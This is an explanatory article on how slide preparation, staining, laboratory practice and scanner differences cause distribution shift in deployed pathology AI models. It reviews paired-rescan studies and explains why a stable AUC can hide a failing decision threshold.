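# Detecting distribution shift in deployed pathology models: scanner and laboratory variation, and checks that need few cases

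## How does a tissue sample become a model's input, and what can change on the way?

Pathologists diagnose cancer and many other diseases by examining thin slices of tissue on glass slides under a microscope. Many hospitals now also scan these slides. The resulting file, a whole-slide image, is detailed enough for a pathologist to zoom from the outline of the sample down to single cells. It can also be the input to a machine-learning model, and researchers and companies have built such models to find tumours, grade them and estimate how patients will fare.

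A pathology model is trained on slides that particular laboratories prepared and particular scanners digitized. At another hospital, the tissue slices may be thicker, the dyes stronger and the scanned colours cooler. A larger share of patients may have cancer, and the pathologists may use a different threshold between two grades. Such differences between a model's training data and the data it receives in use are called distribution shift.

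Some shifts are harmless, but others lead a model to miss cancers. The model's output may give no warning, because it returns a score for every slide, whether or not the slide resembles anything in its training data. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) tried to provide a warning with conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares each new case with cases whose diagnosis is already known. They reported that 49, 10 and 12 prostate biopsies were enough to reveal a shift in three external datasets, meaning datasets from a scanner or laboratory that had supplied none of the training slides. Interpreting results from so few biopsies requires knowing what had changed in the slides, and that starts with how a laboratory turns tissue into an image.

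### From needle to glass slide

A doctor who suspects prostate cancer takes several cores, thin cylinders of tissue, with a hollow needle. The hospital that supplied *The PAR dataset* (2025), a collection of prostate biopsy images from a Middle Eastern population, routinely took six cores from each side of the gland, and cores sometimes broke during removal. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a guide to pathology for computer scientists, lists a typical defect for every step of the workflow. At this first step, the instrument can crush or burn the tissue.

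Tissue soon starts to decay without a blood supply, so staff fix the cores in formalin, a formaldehyde solution that preserves the tissue's structure by linking its proteins together. If fixation is too short, the shapes of cells deteriorate. Formalin also works inward from the surface, and *Making a science out of preanalytics* reports that antibody stains in badly fixed samples get paler towards the middle. A needle core is thin, so this should be less of a problem than in a surgical specimen. US professional societies recommend fixing breast tissue for 6 to 72 hours, with needle biopsies at the shorter end, according to *Recommendations for streamlining precision medicine in breast cancer care in Latin America*. That range is meant to protect antibody tests, but fixation also matters for ordinary image analysis. In *Staining normalization in histopathology*, Khan, Härkönen and colleagues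 (2026) cite their earlier work, in which the choice of fixative changed how well software detected cell nuclei.

Alcohol and xylene then remove the water from the tissue, molten paraffin wax replaces it, and a technician casts the core in a block of wax. How the core lies in the block determines the plane of the later image. Practice also varies at this step. At an oncology centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, staff added a red dye to some blocks to make the pale tissue visible during cutting. Mielcarz, Durślewicz and colleagues (2026), in *The BRIDGE dataset*, report that nobody had standardized the amount of dye, and that the raw sections ranged from colourless through faint pink to intensely coloured.

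A precision slicer called a microtome then cuts the tissue into thin sections. Laboratories choose their own section thickness, usually between 2 and 5 µm (thousandths of a millimetre). Inoue and Yagi (2020), in *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging*, give 3 to 4 µm as usual in Japan and 4 to 5 µm in the United States, but note that these are targets and few people measure the actual thickness. To test the effect of thickness, Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, took normal thyroid tissue from 16 surgical specimens and had one technician cut every block on one microtome at eight thicknesses, from 0.5 to 10 µm. They stained all the slides in a single batch and scanned them on a single scanner.

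Thicker sections came out darker and blurrier, with less distinct nuclei. They are darker because light passes through more dyed material. They are blurrier partly because cells overlap and probably also because the scanner selects a focal plane less reliably. The average brightness of nuclei differed significantly from the 3 µm reference at both 2 µm and 5 µm, which are ordinary settings in routine laboratories. The measured area of nuclei also grew with thickness up to 4 µm. Large, dark nuclei are among the features that make pathologists suspect cancer, so a thicker cut could conceivably push a model's scores in a particular direction rather than merely add noise. Shah and colleagues did not test this, because they measured image features, not diagnoses.

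A section without dye is nearly transparent, so laboratories usually stain it with hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colour nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. In Bydgoszcz the slides spent 30 minutes in an oven at 60 °C and then 10 minutes in xylene to remove the wax. A machine then rehydrated the tissue, applied hematoxylin, washed out the excess, turned the remaining dye blue, added eosin and dried the section again. Small changes at any step alter the colours. *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology* describes test slides coated with a film that takes up dye much as tissue does. Uptake rose linearly with staining time (correlation 0.99), and staining varied both within and between machines. *Computational pathology for musculoskeletal conditions using machine learning* lists the acidity of the reagents, the number of washes and the slow oxidation of stored slides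 as other causes of variation. The colours also depend on pathologists' preferences. *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* notes that some like more hematoxylin and others more eosin.

Inoue and Yagi cite an experiment in which the balance of the two dyes differed by 0.47% on average between slides stained on the same day and by 8.32% between slides stained on different days. The best evidence on differences between laboratories comes from Khan and colleagues, who sent 3 µm sections from the same blocks of sken, kidney and colon to 66 laboratories in 11 countries, asked each to apply its routine H&E stain, and scanned all the slides on one device. Because the blocks, section thickness and scanner were the same, the marked differences in colour must come almost entirely from staining. Some slides were too dark, some too pale and some uneven.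 Because each laboratory stained only one slide, the experiment cannot separate a laboratory's usual staining from chance variation on the day.

Finally, a thin cover of glass or film goes over the tissue. Trapped air leaves bubbles, and tissue that sticks out beyond the cover appears dark and blurred.

Pathologists cope with most of this variation. Human vision compensates for a change of tint. Pathologists who cannot read a slide can also usually order a new section from the block, whereas a model has only the image file.

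### From glass slide to pixels

A slide scanner is a microscope with a camera, a motor and software. Its optical resolution and pixel size are easy to confuse. Optical resolution is the smallest distance at which two points still appear separate, and it depends on the lens's numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. Pixel size is the width of tissue that one pixel covers. Dammak and colleagues give the example of two scanners that both operate at 40× magnification, one at 0.5 µm per pixel and the other at 0.25. A nucleus 8 µm across spans 16 pixels in the first image and 32 in the second. Software can resample both images to a common pixel size, but this doesn't restore detail that a weaker lens failed to capture.

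A lens with a high numerical aperture resolves finer texture but keeps only a very thin layer in focus, according to *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology*. Tissue on glass is never perfectly flat, so scanners adjust their focus as they go, but the need to scan quickly limits how often they can do so and leaves patches of blur. A model may mistake out-of-focus normal tissue for tumour, as Yang, Sun and colleagues (2023) report in *Preparing Data for Artificial Intelligence in Pathology with Clinical-Grade Performance*.

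Scanners also differ in colour because of their lamps, sensors and white-balance software. Inoue and Yagi point out that every vendor applies a proprietary colour correction, with differences even between models from one company. *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images*, a study of an antibody stain for breast cancer, describes one scanner as warm in tone, another as cold and a third as neutral but noisier. Each scanner was at a different institution and scanned that institution's slides, so some of the contrast may come from the laboratories. Isolating the scanner's effect requires a paired rescan, in which the same glass slide goes through two or more scanners.

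The scanner also assembles and stores the image. Some scanners photograph the slide in rectangles and stitch them together, which can leave seams or cut a cell in two. Others scan in strips, which can leave faint bands. A large slide scanned at 40× is more than 100,000 pixels on each side and over 10 gigabytes, so manufacturers compress the file. Common methods such as JPEG discard fine detail to save space, and a setting controls how much.

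### From pixels to a diagnosis

An ordinary network can't process an image of that size at once, so software first removes the empty glass and cuts the tissue into square patches. With patches of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, an image 100,000 pixels square would yield about 9,500 patches before the background is removed; a needle core yields far fewer. A network then processes each patch. In many current systems, this network is a foundation model already trained on a very large number of unlabelled images. It turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the patch's content. A smaller model then weighs and combines the embeddings into one output for the slide. Other systems use the network to score each patch directly and then combine the scores.

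A bubble or a fold spoils a few patches, and the rest may outweigh them when the model combines the scores, unless it is designed to rely on the most suspicious patch. A new stain or scanner alters every patch, and if it lowers each score slightly, combining thousands of patches does not cancel the change.

Foundation models have reduced the problem but not removed it, as *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (2026) concludes for staining. Hou and Huang (2026) note in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* that a scanner's optics, focus, compression and colour processing can change the embedding of the same glass slide.

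For a prostate core the output answers two questions. One is whether the core is benign or contains cancer. The other, if there is cancer, is how aggressive it looks. Pathologists express this as a Gleason score, two numbers that rate the growth patterns in the tumour, with the predominant pattern first and 5 as the most disordered. The International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP) condenses the scores into five grades:

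| ISUP grade | Gleason scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 3 |
| 2 | 3 + 4 |
| 3 | 4 + 3 |
| 4 | 4 + 4, 3 + 5, 5 + 3 |
| 5 | 4 + 5, 5 + 4, 5 + 5 |

Grading cancer is much harder for a model than detecting it. On 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as its training data, the model of Olsson and colleagues was wrong about whether cancer was present in 14 cases (2%), but disagreed with the reference pathologist on the grade of 117 of the 354 cancers (33%). Differences between scanners also tend to show up in the grade. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), most slides kept their ISUP grade across three scanners, and most of the others changed by one grade.

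### What exactly shifts

Write x for the image and y for its label, the reference diagnosis. A data set is then a sample from a joint distribution, which splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Each of the common types of shift alters one of these factors and leaves its partner alone.

In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), changes, but the relation between image and diagnosis, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a new scanner may make the same core of benign glands look bluer, but a pathologist would call it benign from either image. Real scanners fit this definition only approximately. If a scanner blurs away the detail that separates benign glands from a small cancer, P(y | x) changes too.

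In prevalence shift, the proportion of each diagnosis, P(y), changes while benign tissue and each grade of cancer look the same. Olsson and colleagues trained their network on biopsies of which 54% were benign; in their three external sets the share was 20%, 33% and 71%. On internal data, their model missed 10 of 354 cancers and flagged 4 of 440 benign cores as cancer. If those error rates stay the same, about 2.4% of the cores that the model classifies as benign contain cancer when 54% of all cores are benign, and about 10% do when 20% are benign.

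A change in diagnostic practice alters P(y | x), so identical images receive different labels. In the Olsson study, one pathologist, Lars Egevad, graded the training slides and most of the test slides, but the pathology department of Stavanger University Hospital in Norway graded its own slides. If patterns 3 and 4 cover nearly equal areas of a core, one reader may grade it 3 + 4 (ISUP 2) and another 4 + 3 (ISUP 3). The model's answer for the same image can then be right by one reader's grade and wrong by the other's.

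In practice these shifts occur together. The Stavanger slides differed from the training data in laboratory, scanner, graders and share of benign cores, so a drop in accuracy there does not show which difference caused it.

### Why a good AUC can hide a failing threshold

Studies usually use the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to summarize how well a model separates cancer from benign tissue. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. In *The case for homebrew AI in diagnostic pathology*, Calderaro, Morement and colleagues (2025) value the AUC because it covers all possible thresholds, and they advise against plain accuracy when one diagnosis dominates. In the Stavanger set, for example, a program that called every core benign would be 71% accurate.

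A clinic, however, uses one threshold. In an invented example, a model scores five benign cores and five with cancer, and the laboratory treats every score of 0.50 or more as cancer. A new scanner then multiplies all the scores by 0.6.

| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of benign cores | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.55 | 0.03, 0.06, 0.12, 0.21, 0.33 |
| Scores of cores with cancer | 0.45, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.27, 0.39, 0.45, 0.51, 0.57 |
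| AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Cancers missed | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| False alarms | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Error rate | 20% | 30% |
| Mean predicted probability of cancer | 0.49 | 0.29 |

The cancer scores higher than the benign core in 24 of the 25 possible pairs, both before and after. Multiplying the scores by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the AUC stays at 24/25. But two more cancers now score below 0.50. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 would restore the old result exactly, but the laboratory needs cases with known diagnoses from the new scanner to find that out.

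The last row of the table concerns probability calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among cores that a well-calibrated model scores at about 0.8, about 80% contain cancer. Half of the ten cores in the table contain cancer, and the old scores average about 0.5, while the new ones average far less. (Probability calibration is different from the colour calibration of a scanner and from the calibration set of labelled cases that conformal prediction uses.) Prevalence shift can also worsen probability calibration without changing the AUC. Where cancer is more common than in the training data, the same ambiguous image should get a higher probability than the model learned to give it.

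### Why the model stays the same

Deployed models do not simply adapt to each new setting, partly for regulatory reasons. Calderaro and colleagues explain that a pathology model on the market needs authorization as a diagnostic device, and that a laboratory that builds its own must validate it locally and answer for its quality. In both cases the evidence applies to one version of the model, and retraining produces a different version whose error rate nobody has yet measured. Continual retraining would also need a steady supply of reference diagnoses from the new setting. Most developers could not maintain a separate version for each hospital, either. Hou and Huang suggest that retraining may be impractical across hospitals and devices, and *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners* takes the same view of adjusting algorithms site by site.

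The model normally stays fixed while scanner settings, staining protocols and patients change. The resulting loss of performance is usually called "model drift", which is a little misleading because the model itself has not changed. No one is well placed to notice these changes. Inoue and Yagi observe that no single person takes part in every step from making a slide to displaying it, and that most people are responsible for only one or two. A technician who opens a new batch of hematoxylin looks at the dye and the stained slide, but may never see the scanned image or the model's output.

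## How much harm does a change of scanner alone do?

A model's accuracy at a new hospital cannot show the effect of the scanner alone, because other things change too, as they did with the Stavanger slides. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) has the same problem. It describes a model that infers from an image how the laboratory fixed the tissue. The model's AUC was 0.94 on slides from a Munich hospital with a Leica scanner, 0.88 on a public collection scanned with a different Leica scanner, and 0.72 at each of two hospitals with Philips and 3DHISTECH scanners. The paper attributes the drop to the scanners, but the laboratory changed along with the scanner, so differences in tissue preparation could account for some or all of the drop.

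### What a paired rescan holds constant

In a paired rescan, both images come from the same stained slide and share one reference diagnosis, so a consistent difference in the model's output must come from digitization. Prevalence is also the same for both scanners, because every case appears once per scanner.

Pairing also gives a more precise estimate of the average shift from a small sample. Suppose a model's scores have the same variance σ² on both scanners, and the two scores of a slide have correlation ρ. With n slides scanned on both, the variance of the estimated average shift is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. If each scanner digitizes a different set of n slides, the variance is 2σ²/n. At a correlation of 0.9, ten paired slides therefore measure the average shift as precisely as 100 separate slides per scanner.

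The images in such a dataset have to be aligned, since two scanners never frame a slide in exactly the same way. For *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) digitized 48 slides on five scanners and used software to match landmarks and align the images. They then took ten regions from each slide, each 800 µm square, which gave 480 regions in five versions each. The scans should also be made close together in time. Some of the older slides used in *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* had faded, and rescanning a slide after several years would mix the effect of fading with that of the scanner.

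An early attempt to measure the scanner's effect, *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021), tested software that finds dividing cells, which pathologists count to help grade breast cancer. All 200 cases came from one Dutch university hospital, but each of four scanners digitized a different 50 cases, so the study lacked the control that paired rescans provide. Experts had marked the dividing cells in the images from three of the scanners. Aubreville trained a standard object detector on images from one scanner at a time and measured its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of dividing cells it found and the share of its detections that were correct.

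The average F1 was 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner. When the training images came from a single other scanner, the average was 0.325 according to the abstract but 0.359 according to the results section, and the six individual results also average 0.359. With either figure, F1 fell by about half. The images came from the same hospital, so a large difference in staining is unlikely. However, each test set held only ten cases, and the dividing cells may have been harder to find in the cases assigned to some scanners. The detector trained on images from one Hamamatsu scanner model scored only 0.578 on images from that same scanner model, while the Aperio detector scored 0.751 on Aperio images. A large scanner effect is plausible, but its size can't be determined from this experiment.

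### Fourteen networks on the same slides

In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) used a larger set of paired rescans. They took 384 breast cancer slides from a Stockholm hospital, one per patient, and scanned each on five devices: a Philips scanner, two compact Grundium models (the Ocus20, which magnifies 20×, and the Ocus40) and two units of the same Hamamatsu model. The two Hamamatsu units serve as a control because their images should hardly differ.

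Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, found that all five foundation models they tested were sensitive to the scanner, and proposed a training method to reduce the effect. Thiringer and colleagues later tested 13 pathology models and, as a baseline, a network trained on ordinary photographs, all as their developers had released them. They resampled all images to 0.435 µm per pixel, so that a patch covered the same width of tissue on every scanner, and averaged the patch embeddings into one embedding per slide.

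#### Embeddings

One test takes the embedding of a slide from one scanner and finds the nearest of the 384 embeddings from another scanner. The match is correct if both embeddings come from the same slide. A random guess would be right once in 384 attempts. Between the Ocus20 and the Philips scanner, the model CONCHv1.5 matched 81.8% of slides correctly, while Phikon-v2 matched only 25.8%. With Phikon-v2, nearly three quarters of the slides were therefore closer to another patient's tumour than to their own second scan. Between the two Hamamatsu scanners, matching was almost perfect for every model.

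A small distance between two scans of a slide doesn't by itself show that a model is useful, though, because a network that gave every image the same embedding would have no distance between scans and could not diagnose anything. The photograph-trained baseline had the smallest distances of all, but only because it placed all slides close together, and it ranked near the bottom at matching slides.

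#### AUC and decisions

To measure how much this affects predictions, Thiringer and colleagues trained small classifiers on the embeddings of slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection from more than 40 sites, then applied the classifiers to the Stockholm slides. Three of the five tasks were to predict whether a tumour carried the estrogen receptor (ER), the progesterone receptor (PR) or HER2, proteins that guide the choice of treatment. The other two were to separate grade 1 from grade 3 tumours, and to separate all three grades from one another.

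The AUC was largely similar across scanners. The main exception was grading, where most networks did consistently worse on images from the Ocus20. Most of the networks would seem robust if judged by AUC alone.

The individual decisions were less stable. Thiringer and colleagues treated the five scanners as five raters of the same slide and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

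A value of 1 means every slide gets the same answer on all scanners, and 0 means agreement is no better than chance. The values ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on the estrogen receptor.

How bad is 0.4? Only 8.8% of the Stockholm tumours were HER2-positive. If a classifier also called 8.8% of slides positive, two scanners would agree on 84% of slides by chance, and a kappa of 0.4 would correspond to agreement on 90%. That sounds respectable, but most of the agreement would concern negative slides. A slide that was positive on one scanner would have only a 45% chance of being positive on another. (The true figure depends on how many slides the classifier called positive.)

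#### Probabilities

Thiringer and colleagues also plotted each slide's predicted probability on one scanner against its probability on another. If the scanner made no difference, all points would lie on the diagonal. For most pairs of scanners, the smoothed curve departed systematically from the diagonal, but in the examples they highlight, the curve for the two Hamamatsu units stayed almost exactly on it. The order of the slides changed little but the probabilities shifted, much as in the invented example where a new scanner multiplied every score by 0.6. A threshold chosen on one scanner may therefore not suit another.

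The authors describe this as a probability calibration problem, but their plots compare predictions between scanners, not with the patients' actual diagnoses, so they can't show which scanner yields the more accurate probabilities. However, the patients are the same throughout, so if the average predicted probability differs between two scanners, at most one average can equal the true proportion of positive cases.

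#### Which models held up best?

| Model | Pretraining data | Stability of embeddings | Agreement of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH and CONCHv1.5 | Images with captions | Among the best on all measures | Highest on four of five tasks |
| H0-mini | About 500,000 slides, mostly through a larger model | Mostly good | Better than the larger model it learned from |
| CTransPath | Over 30,000 slides | Sometimes better than much larger models | Among the best on four of five tasks |
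| UNI2-h | Over 350,000 slides | Large distances between scans of one slide | Moderate to high |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million slides | Among the weakest | Moderate to high |
| Phikon-v2 | About 58,000 slides | Among the weakest | Among the weakest |

Training on more slides did not reliably make embeddings more stable. Virchow2 learned from about a hundred times as many slides as CTransPath, yet its embeddings were among the least stable. Newer versions were not consistently better than older ones either. Thiringer and colleagues think that CONCH benefited from varied training images, which included more than a million captioned pictures from the medical literature. The captions may also have helped by rewarding the network for recognizing tissue rather than colour. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

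The more stable networks, CONCH, CONCHv1.5 and H0-mini, did not have the highest AUCs, although the differences among the stronger networks were within the margin of error. H0-mini's probabilities shifted between scanners even though its embeddings were fairly stable. The authors judged none of the 14 networks satisfactory.

That conclusion applies to unmodified networks with one kind of classifier on top, and to breast cancer from a single hospital. The team deliberately left out colour correction and other countermeasures. A finished product can include them, and its developer can also choose a threshold for each site.

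### Why do some systems tolerate a new scanner?

One such product, MSIntuit, checks slides of colorectal cancer for signs of microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of DNA errors that affects treatment and can point to an inherited cancer risk. It is meant to rule out patients who don't need the standard laboratory test. In *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* (Saillard, Dubois and colleagues, 2023), its developer, Owkin, digitized slides from 600 consecutive patients on a Philips and a Ventana scanner. The training images had come from neither scanner model.

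On the 536 slides that passed a quality check on both scanners, the tool's AUC was 0.88 with either scanner. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98 and differed by 0.01 on average. The average difference matters because if a new scanner multiplied every score by 0.6, the new scores would still correlate perfectly with the old ones. The tool missed 2 of 83 MSI tumours on the Ventana images and 4 of 86 on the Philips images, and on both it ruled out MSI in almost half of the patients without it.

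Even so, some slides changed category. The kappa between the scanners was 0.82. Since the tool ruled out about 40% of all slides on each scanner, this means roughly 9% of slides got a different answer. The change of scanner may not explain all of these differences. Saillard and colleagues also digitized 30 slides eight times each on the Philips scanner, and the kappa among those repeat scans was also 0.82. The two values come from different sets of slides and are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that switching scanners added little to the variation of an ordinary rescan. Thiringer and colleagues' two Hamamatsu units provide a similar baseline, which helps separate the effect of a new scanner from noise that the old one also produces.

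MSIntuit's tolerance of scanner changes seems to depend most on the network that computes its embeddings. When Saillard and colleagues replaced that network with one trained on photographs, the correlation between scanners fell from 0.98 to 0.82. It was 0.70 with a network trained to recognize nine types of colorectal tissue, and 0.58 with a separately published method. MSIntuit's own network was trained on four million colorectal image patches, which the developers randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred during training. They believe this made the network insensitive to such differences.

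This can't be the whole explanation, because Thiringer and colleagues point out that the foundation models they tested were also trained with extensive image alteration, and most remained sensitive. MSIntuit's network had only one organ to learn. Its test was also easier in one respect, because it involved only one pair of scanners. In the Stockholm experiment, the size of the shift depended heavily on the pair, so a good result on two scanners does not guarantee a good result on a third.

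MSIntuit has two further safeguards. The first is a quality check, which sent 2 to 3% of slides back for rescanning because of large blurry areas. Pathologists had missed the blur, which was visible only at high magnification. Among slides without MSI, the median score was 0.29 for the blurry scans and 0.21 for the repeat scans, close to the tool's threshold of about 0.20. The second safeguard is a local threshold, which the company sets at each new laboratory using 30 known MSI slides, so that the tool misses one of them. In this study, the thresholds were nearly identical, 0.2005 for the Philips scanner and 0.2020 for the Ventana, so setting them separately made little difference. It would have protected the tool's sensitivity if the scores had shifted.

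Training on images from several scanners is another possible way to limit the harm. In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, Skrede, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) developed a model that outlines tumours, using more than 20,000 images from two scanners. They tested it on colorectal slides that they had digitized on five scanners. They measured its overlap with a pathologist's outline by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The average coefficient was between 82.9% and 84.6% on every scanner. For comparison, two pathologists' outlines overlapped by 77% on a set of breast cancers.

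The task may also have helped. Outlining a large tumour depends on coarse structure, and Skrede and colleagues' model works at 1 µm per pixel. To recognize a dividing cell, a model needs the shape of its chromosomes, whose details measure a few micrometres or less, so blur or a weaker lens can obscure them. No study here tried both tasks on the same rescans, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

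The three models in *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* graded prostate biopsies consistently across Hamamatsu, Leica and Grundium scanners. Their agreement across scanners, measured by a weighted kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, averaged 0.956 for a model trained from start to finish on prostate biopsies, and 0.929 and 0.905 for models built on the foundation models Virchow2 and UNI. Pathologists grading a subset of the slides reached 0.799 with each other. The study protocol *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* provides for 287 prostate slides on five scanners and another 503 on two, so a larger test may follow.

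Some reports that models tolerate a change of scanner give less reason for confidence. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, a model that predicts EGFR mutations in lung cancer had AUCs of 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884 on slides from Philips, Aperio and Pramana scanners. These AUCs are reassuring about how well the model ranks patients, but by themselves they don't show whether one threshold would work on all three scanners.

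### Does the type of imaging matter?

*The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares the effect of a scanner change across three types of radiology imaging. The researchers divided seven public datasets of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), X-ray and computed tomography (CT) by scanner manufacturer. For each dataset, they trained a model on one part and tested it on both, repeating the process ten times. The AUC fell in 10 of the 13 comparisons they list. The average change was −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-ray and −0.02 for CT.

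Guo and colleagues suggest that the order reflects how standardized each type of imaging is. An MRI operator can choose several timing and angle settings that alter the contrast between tissues, and these settings differ between manufacturers. CT has adjustable settings too, but practice is more uniform. If they are right, slide scanning should resemble MRI more than CT, because every vendor applies its own colour correction.

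But the evidence for this order is weak. The MRI average depends heavily on one prostate model trained on Siemens images, whose AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.505, no better than guessing. Without that result, the average MRI change would be −0.034, a smaller drop than the X-ray average. The X-ray figure comes from a single dataset, in which the AUC fell by 0.018 in one direction and by 0.116 in the other. The patients also differed between manufacturers, as they did in the mitosis study. Radiologists can rarely avoid this problem by scanning the same patient on two machines, because a second X-ray or CT scan would expose the patient to more radiation. A pathology laboratory can scan the same glass slide on every scanner it has access to.

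### When does a different image become a wrong diagnosis?

Images from different scanners can differ clearly without any loss of accuracy. Aubreville measured the distance between scanners by how well a small classifier could recognize the scanner from the last layer of the mitosis detector. On this standard measure, 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect recognition. The average was 0.82, so the scanners were easy to tell apart, but the distance had almost no correlation with the detector's F1 score (0.039). The pair of scanners with the smallest distance, 0.567, had one of the worst F1 scores, 0.190.

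A change of scanner can even help. Wilm, Fragoso and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, digitized 44 skin tumours from dogs on five scanners and trained a model to outline the tumours using images from one scanner, an Aperio CS2. They scored it by dividing the area its outlines shared with the reference by the total area covered by either. The model scored 0.76 on the CS2 and between 0.78 and 0.84 on the four unfamiliar scanners. It underestimated the tumour area on CS2 images, perhaps because they had less contrast or separated the two dyes less clearly than images from the other scanners. A training method that brought the embeddings from different scanners closer together raised the scores on the unfamiliar scanners by only 0.01 to 0.02. With nine tumours in the test set, such small differences are uncertain.

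When a model uses a fixed threshold t, a decision changes only if the score crosses t. Suppose a new scanner lowers every score by a small amount δ. Cases that used to score less than δ above the threshold then change from positive to negative. Their share of all cases is roughly δ · f(t), where f(t) is the density of scores at t. The same scanner could therefore change 2% of decisions in one set of biopsies and 15% in another, depending on how many score within that narrow band.

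Changing the scanner disturbs some decisions more than others, partly because some have more cases near a threshold. Many prostate cancers fall near the border between two neighbouring grades, while most biopsies are either clearly benign or clearly cancerous. MSIntuit's threshold lies close to the middle of the scores for patients without MSI, so a tiny shift moves many of them across it. Tumours with MSI mostly score far higher and stay above it. A patient without MSI who crosses the threshold gets one laboratory test too many or too few, and the missing test would have been negative anyway. The same shift in scores does more harm when it causes a prostate model to miss a small cancer.

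## How much does a change of laboratory or hospital add?

A laboratory can scan one glass slide on several scanners, but a tissue section can be stained only once, so testing another laboratory's stain requires a second section with slightly different tissue. In a comparison between hospitals, the scanner, patients and pathologists usually differ as well.

The remedy depends on which of these differences lowers a model's accuracy. Correcting the colours may help if the local stain is pale, but not if the local pathologists set the boundary between two grades differently. None of the studies below separates the effects of all these differences, though some hold several of them constant.

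### Four hospitals on one scanner

Greenberg, Samueli and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-assisted diagnosis of Hirschsprung's disease*, tested software that searches bowel tissue for ganglion cells, the nerve cells whose absence is the sign of Hirschsprung's disease, a congenital disorder. The software scores each candidate image from 0 to 1, and a pathologist then judges the highest-scoring images. It was trained on slides that one hospital in Tel Aviv had prepared and scanned on a Philips device.

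The researchers used the same Philips scanner for cases from that hospital and three others. They also scanned some of the Tel Aviv cases on two other scanners. They counted an error when the software and the pathologist strongly disagreed about a set of images, for example when the pathologist was certain of a ganglion cell and the software's score was below 0.3.

| Hospital | Scanner | Error rate |
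|---|---|---|
| Tel Aviv | Philips | 3.9% |
| Tel Aviv | Hamamatsu | 3.2% |
| Tel Aviv | 3DHISTECH | 9.8% |
| Beersheba | Philips | 7.1% |
| Haifa | Philips | 10.8% |
| Afula | Philips | 6.0% |

The worst new hospital and the worst new scanner lowered performance by about the same amount, but the kind of error changed more than the total. On Tel Aviv slides, the software missed ganglion cells in 0.45% of image sets and raised false alarms in 3.45%. At the other three hospitals, it missed them in 5.4% to 9.8% and raised false alarms in 0.3% to 1.2%. Unfamiliar staining that lowered all the scores would produce this pattern, much as the invented scanner that multiplied every score by 0.6 would.

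Differences between the patients could explain part of the gap. The developers had also adjusted the software beforehand with two cases from each new hospital, although they reported a gain of less than 1% from this. The practical harm was small because a pathologist made the final decision. Together, the pathologist and software found ganglion cells in 99.2% of the Philips-scanned cases that contained them.

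### Thirteen stains and seven scanners

The PLISM dataset comes closer to separating the effects of staining and scanning. Ochi, Komura and colleagues describe it in *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models* (2024). They started with a tissue microarray, a block holding small pieces of 46 types of tissue from patients at one Tokyo hospital. They cut consecutive sections from the block, stained each with a different H&E protocol, and scanned all 13 slides on seven scanners, which gave 91 combinations of stain and scanner. A researcher can therefore compare two scanners on the same stained slide, or two stains on the same scanner, with the patients and tissue fixation unchanged.

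Ochi and colleagues chose their staining protocols to cover a wide range. They took 12 of 64 recipes, two for each of six hematoxylin solutions. One recipe in each pair made the two dyes look as different as possible, and the other made them look as similar as possible. The thirteenth protocol was their laboratory's routine stain. Time in hematoxylin ranged from half a minute to about 24 hours. Ochi and colleagues call the two overnight recipes impractical for a clinic, and *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* excludes both as unrealistically intense.

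Ochi and colleagues also found that the device accounted for more of the variation in hue than the stain did, while the stain accounted for more of the variation in saturation and brightness. But six of the 13 devices in that comparison were smartphones attached to a microscope, so the result for hue doesn't apply to slide scanners.

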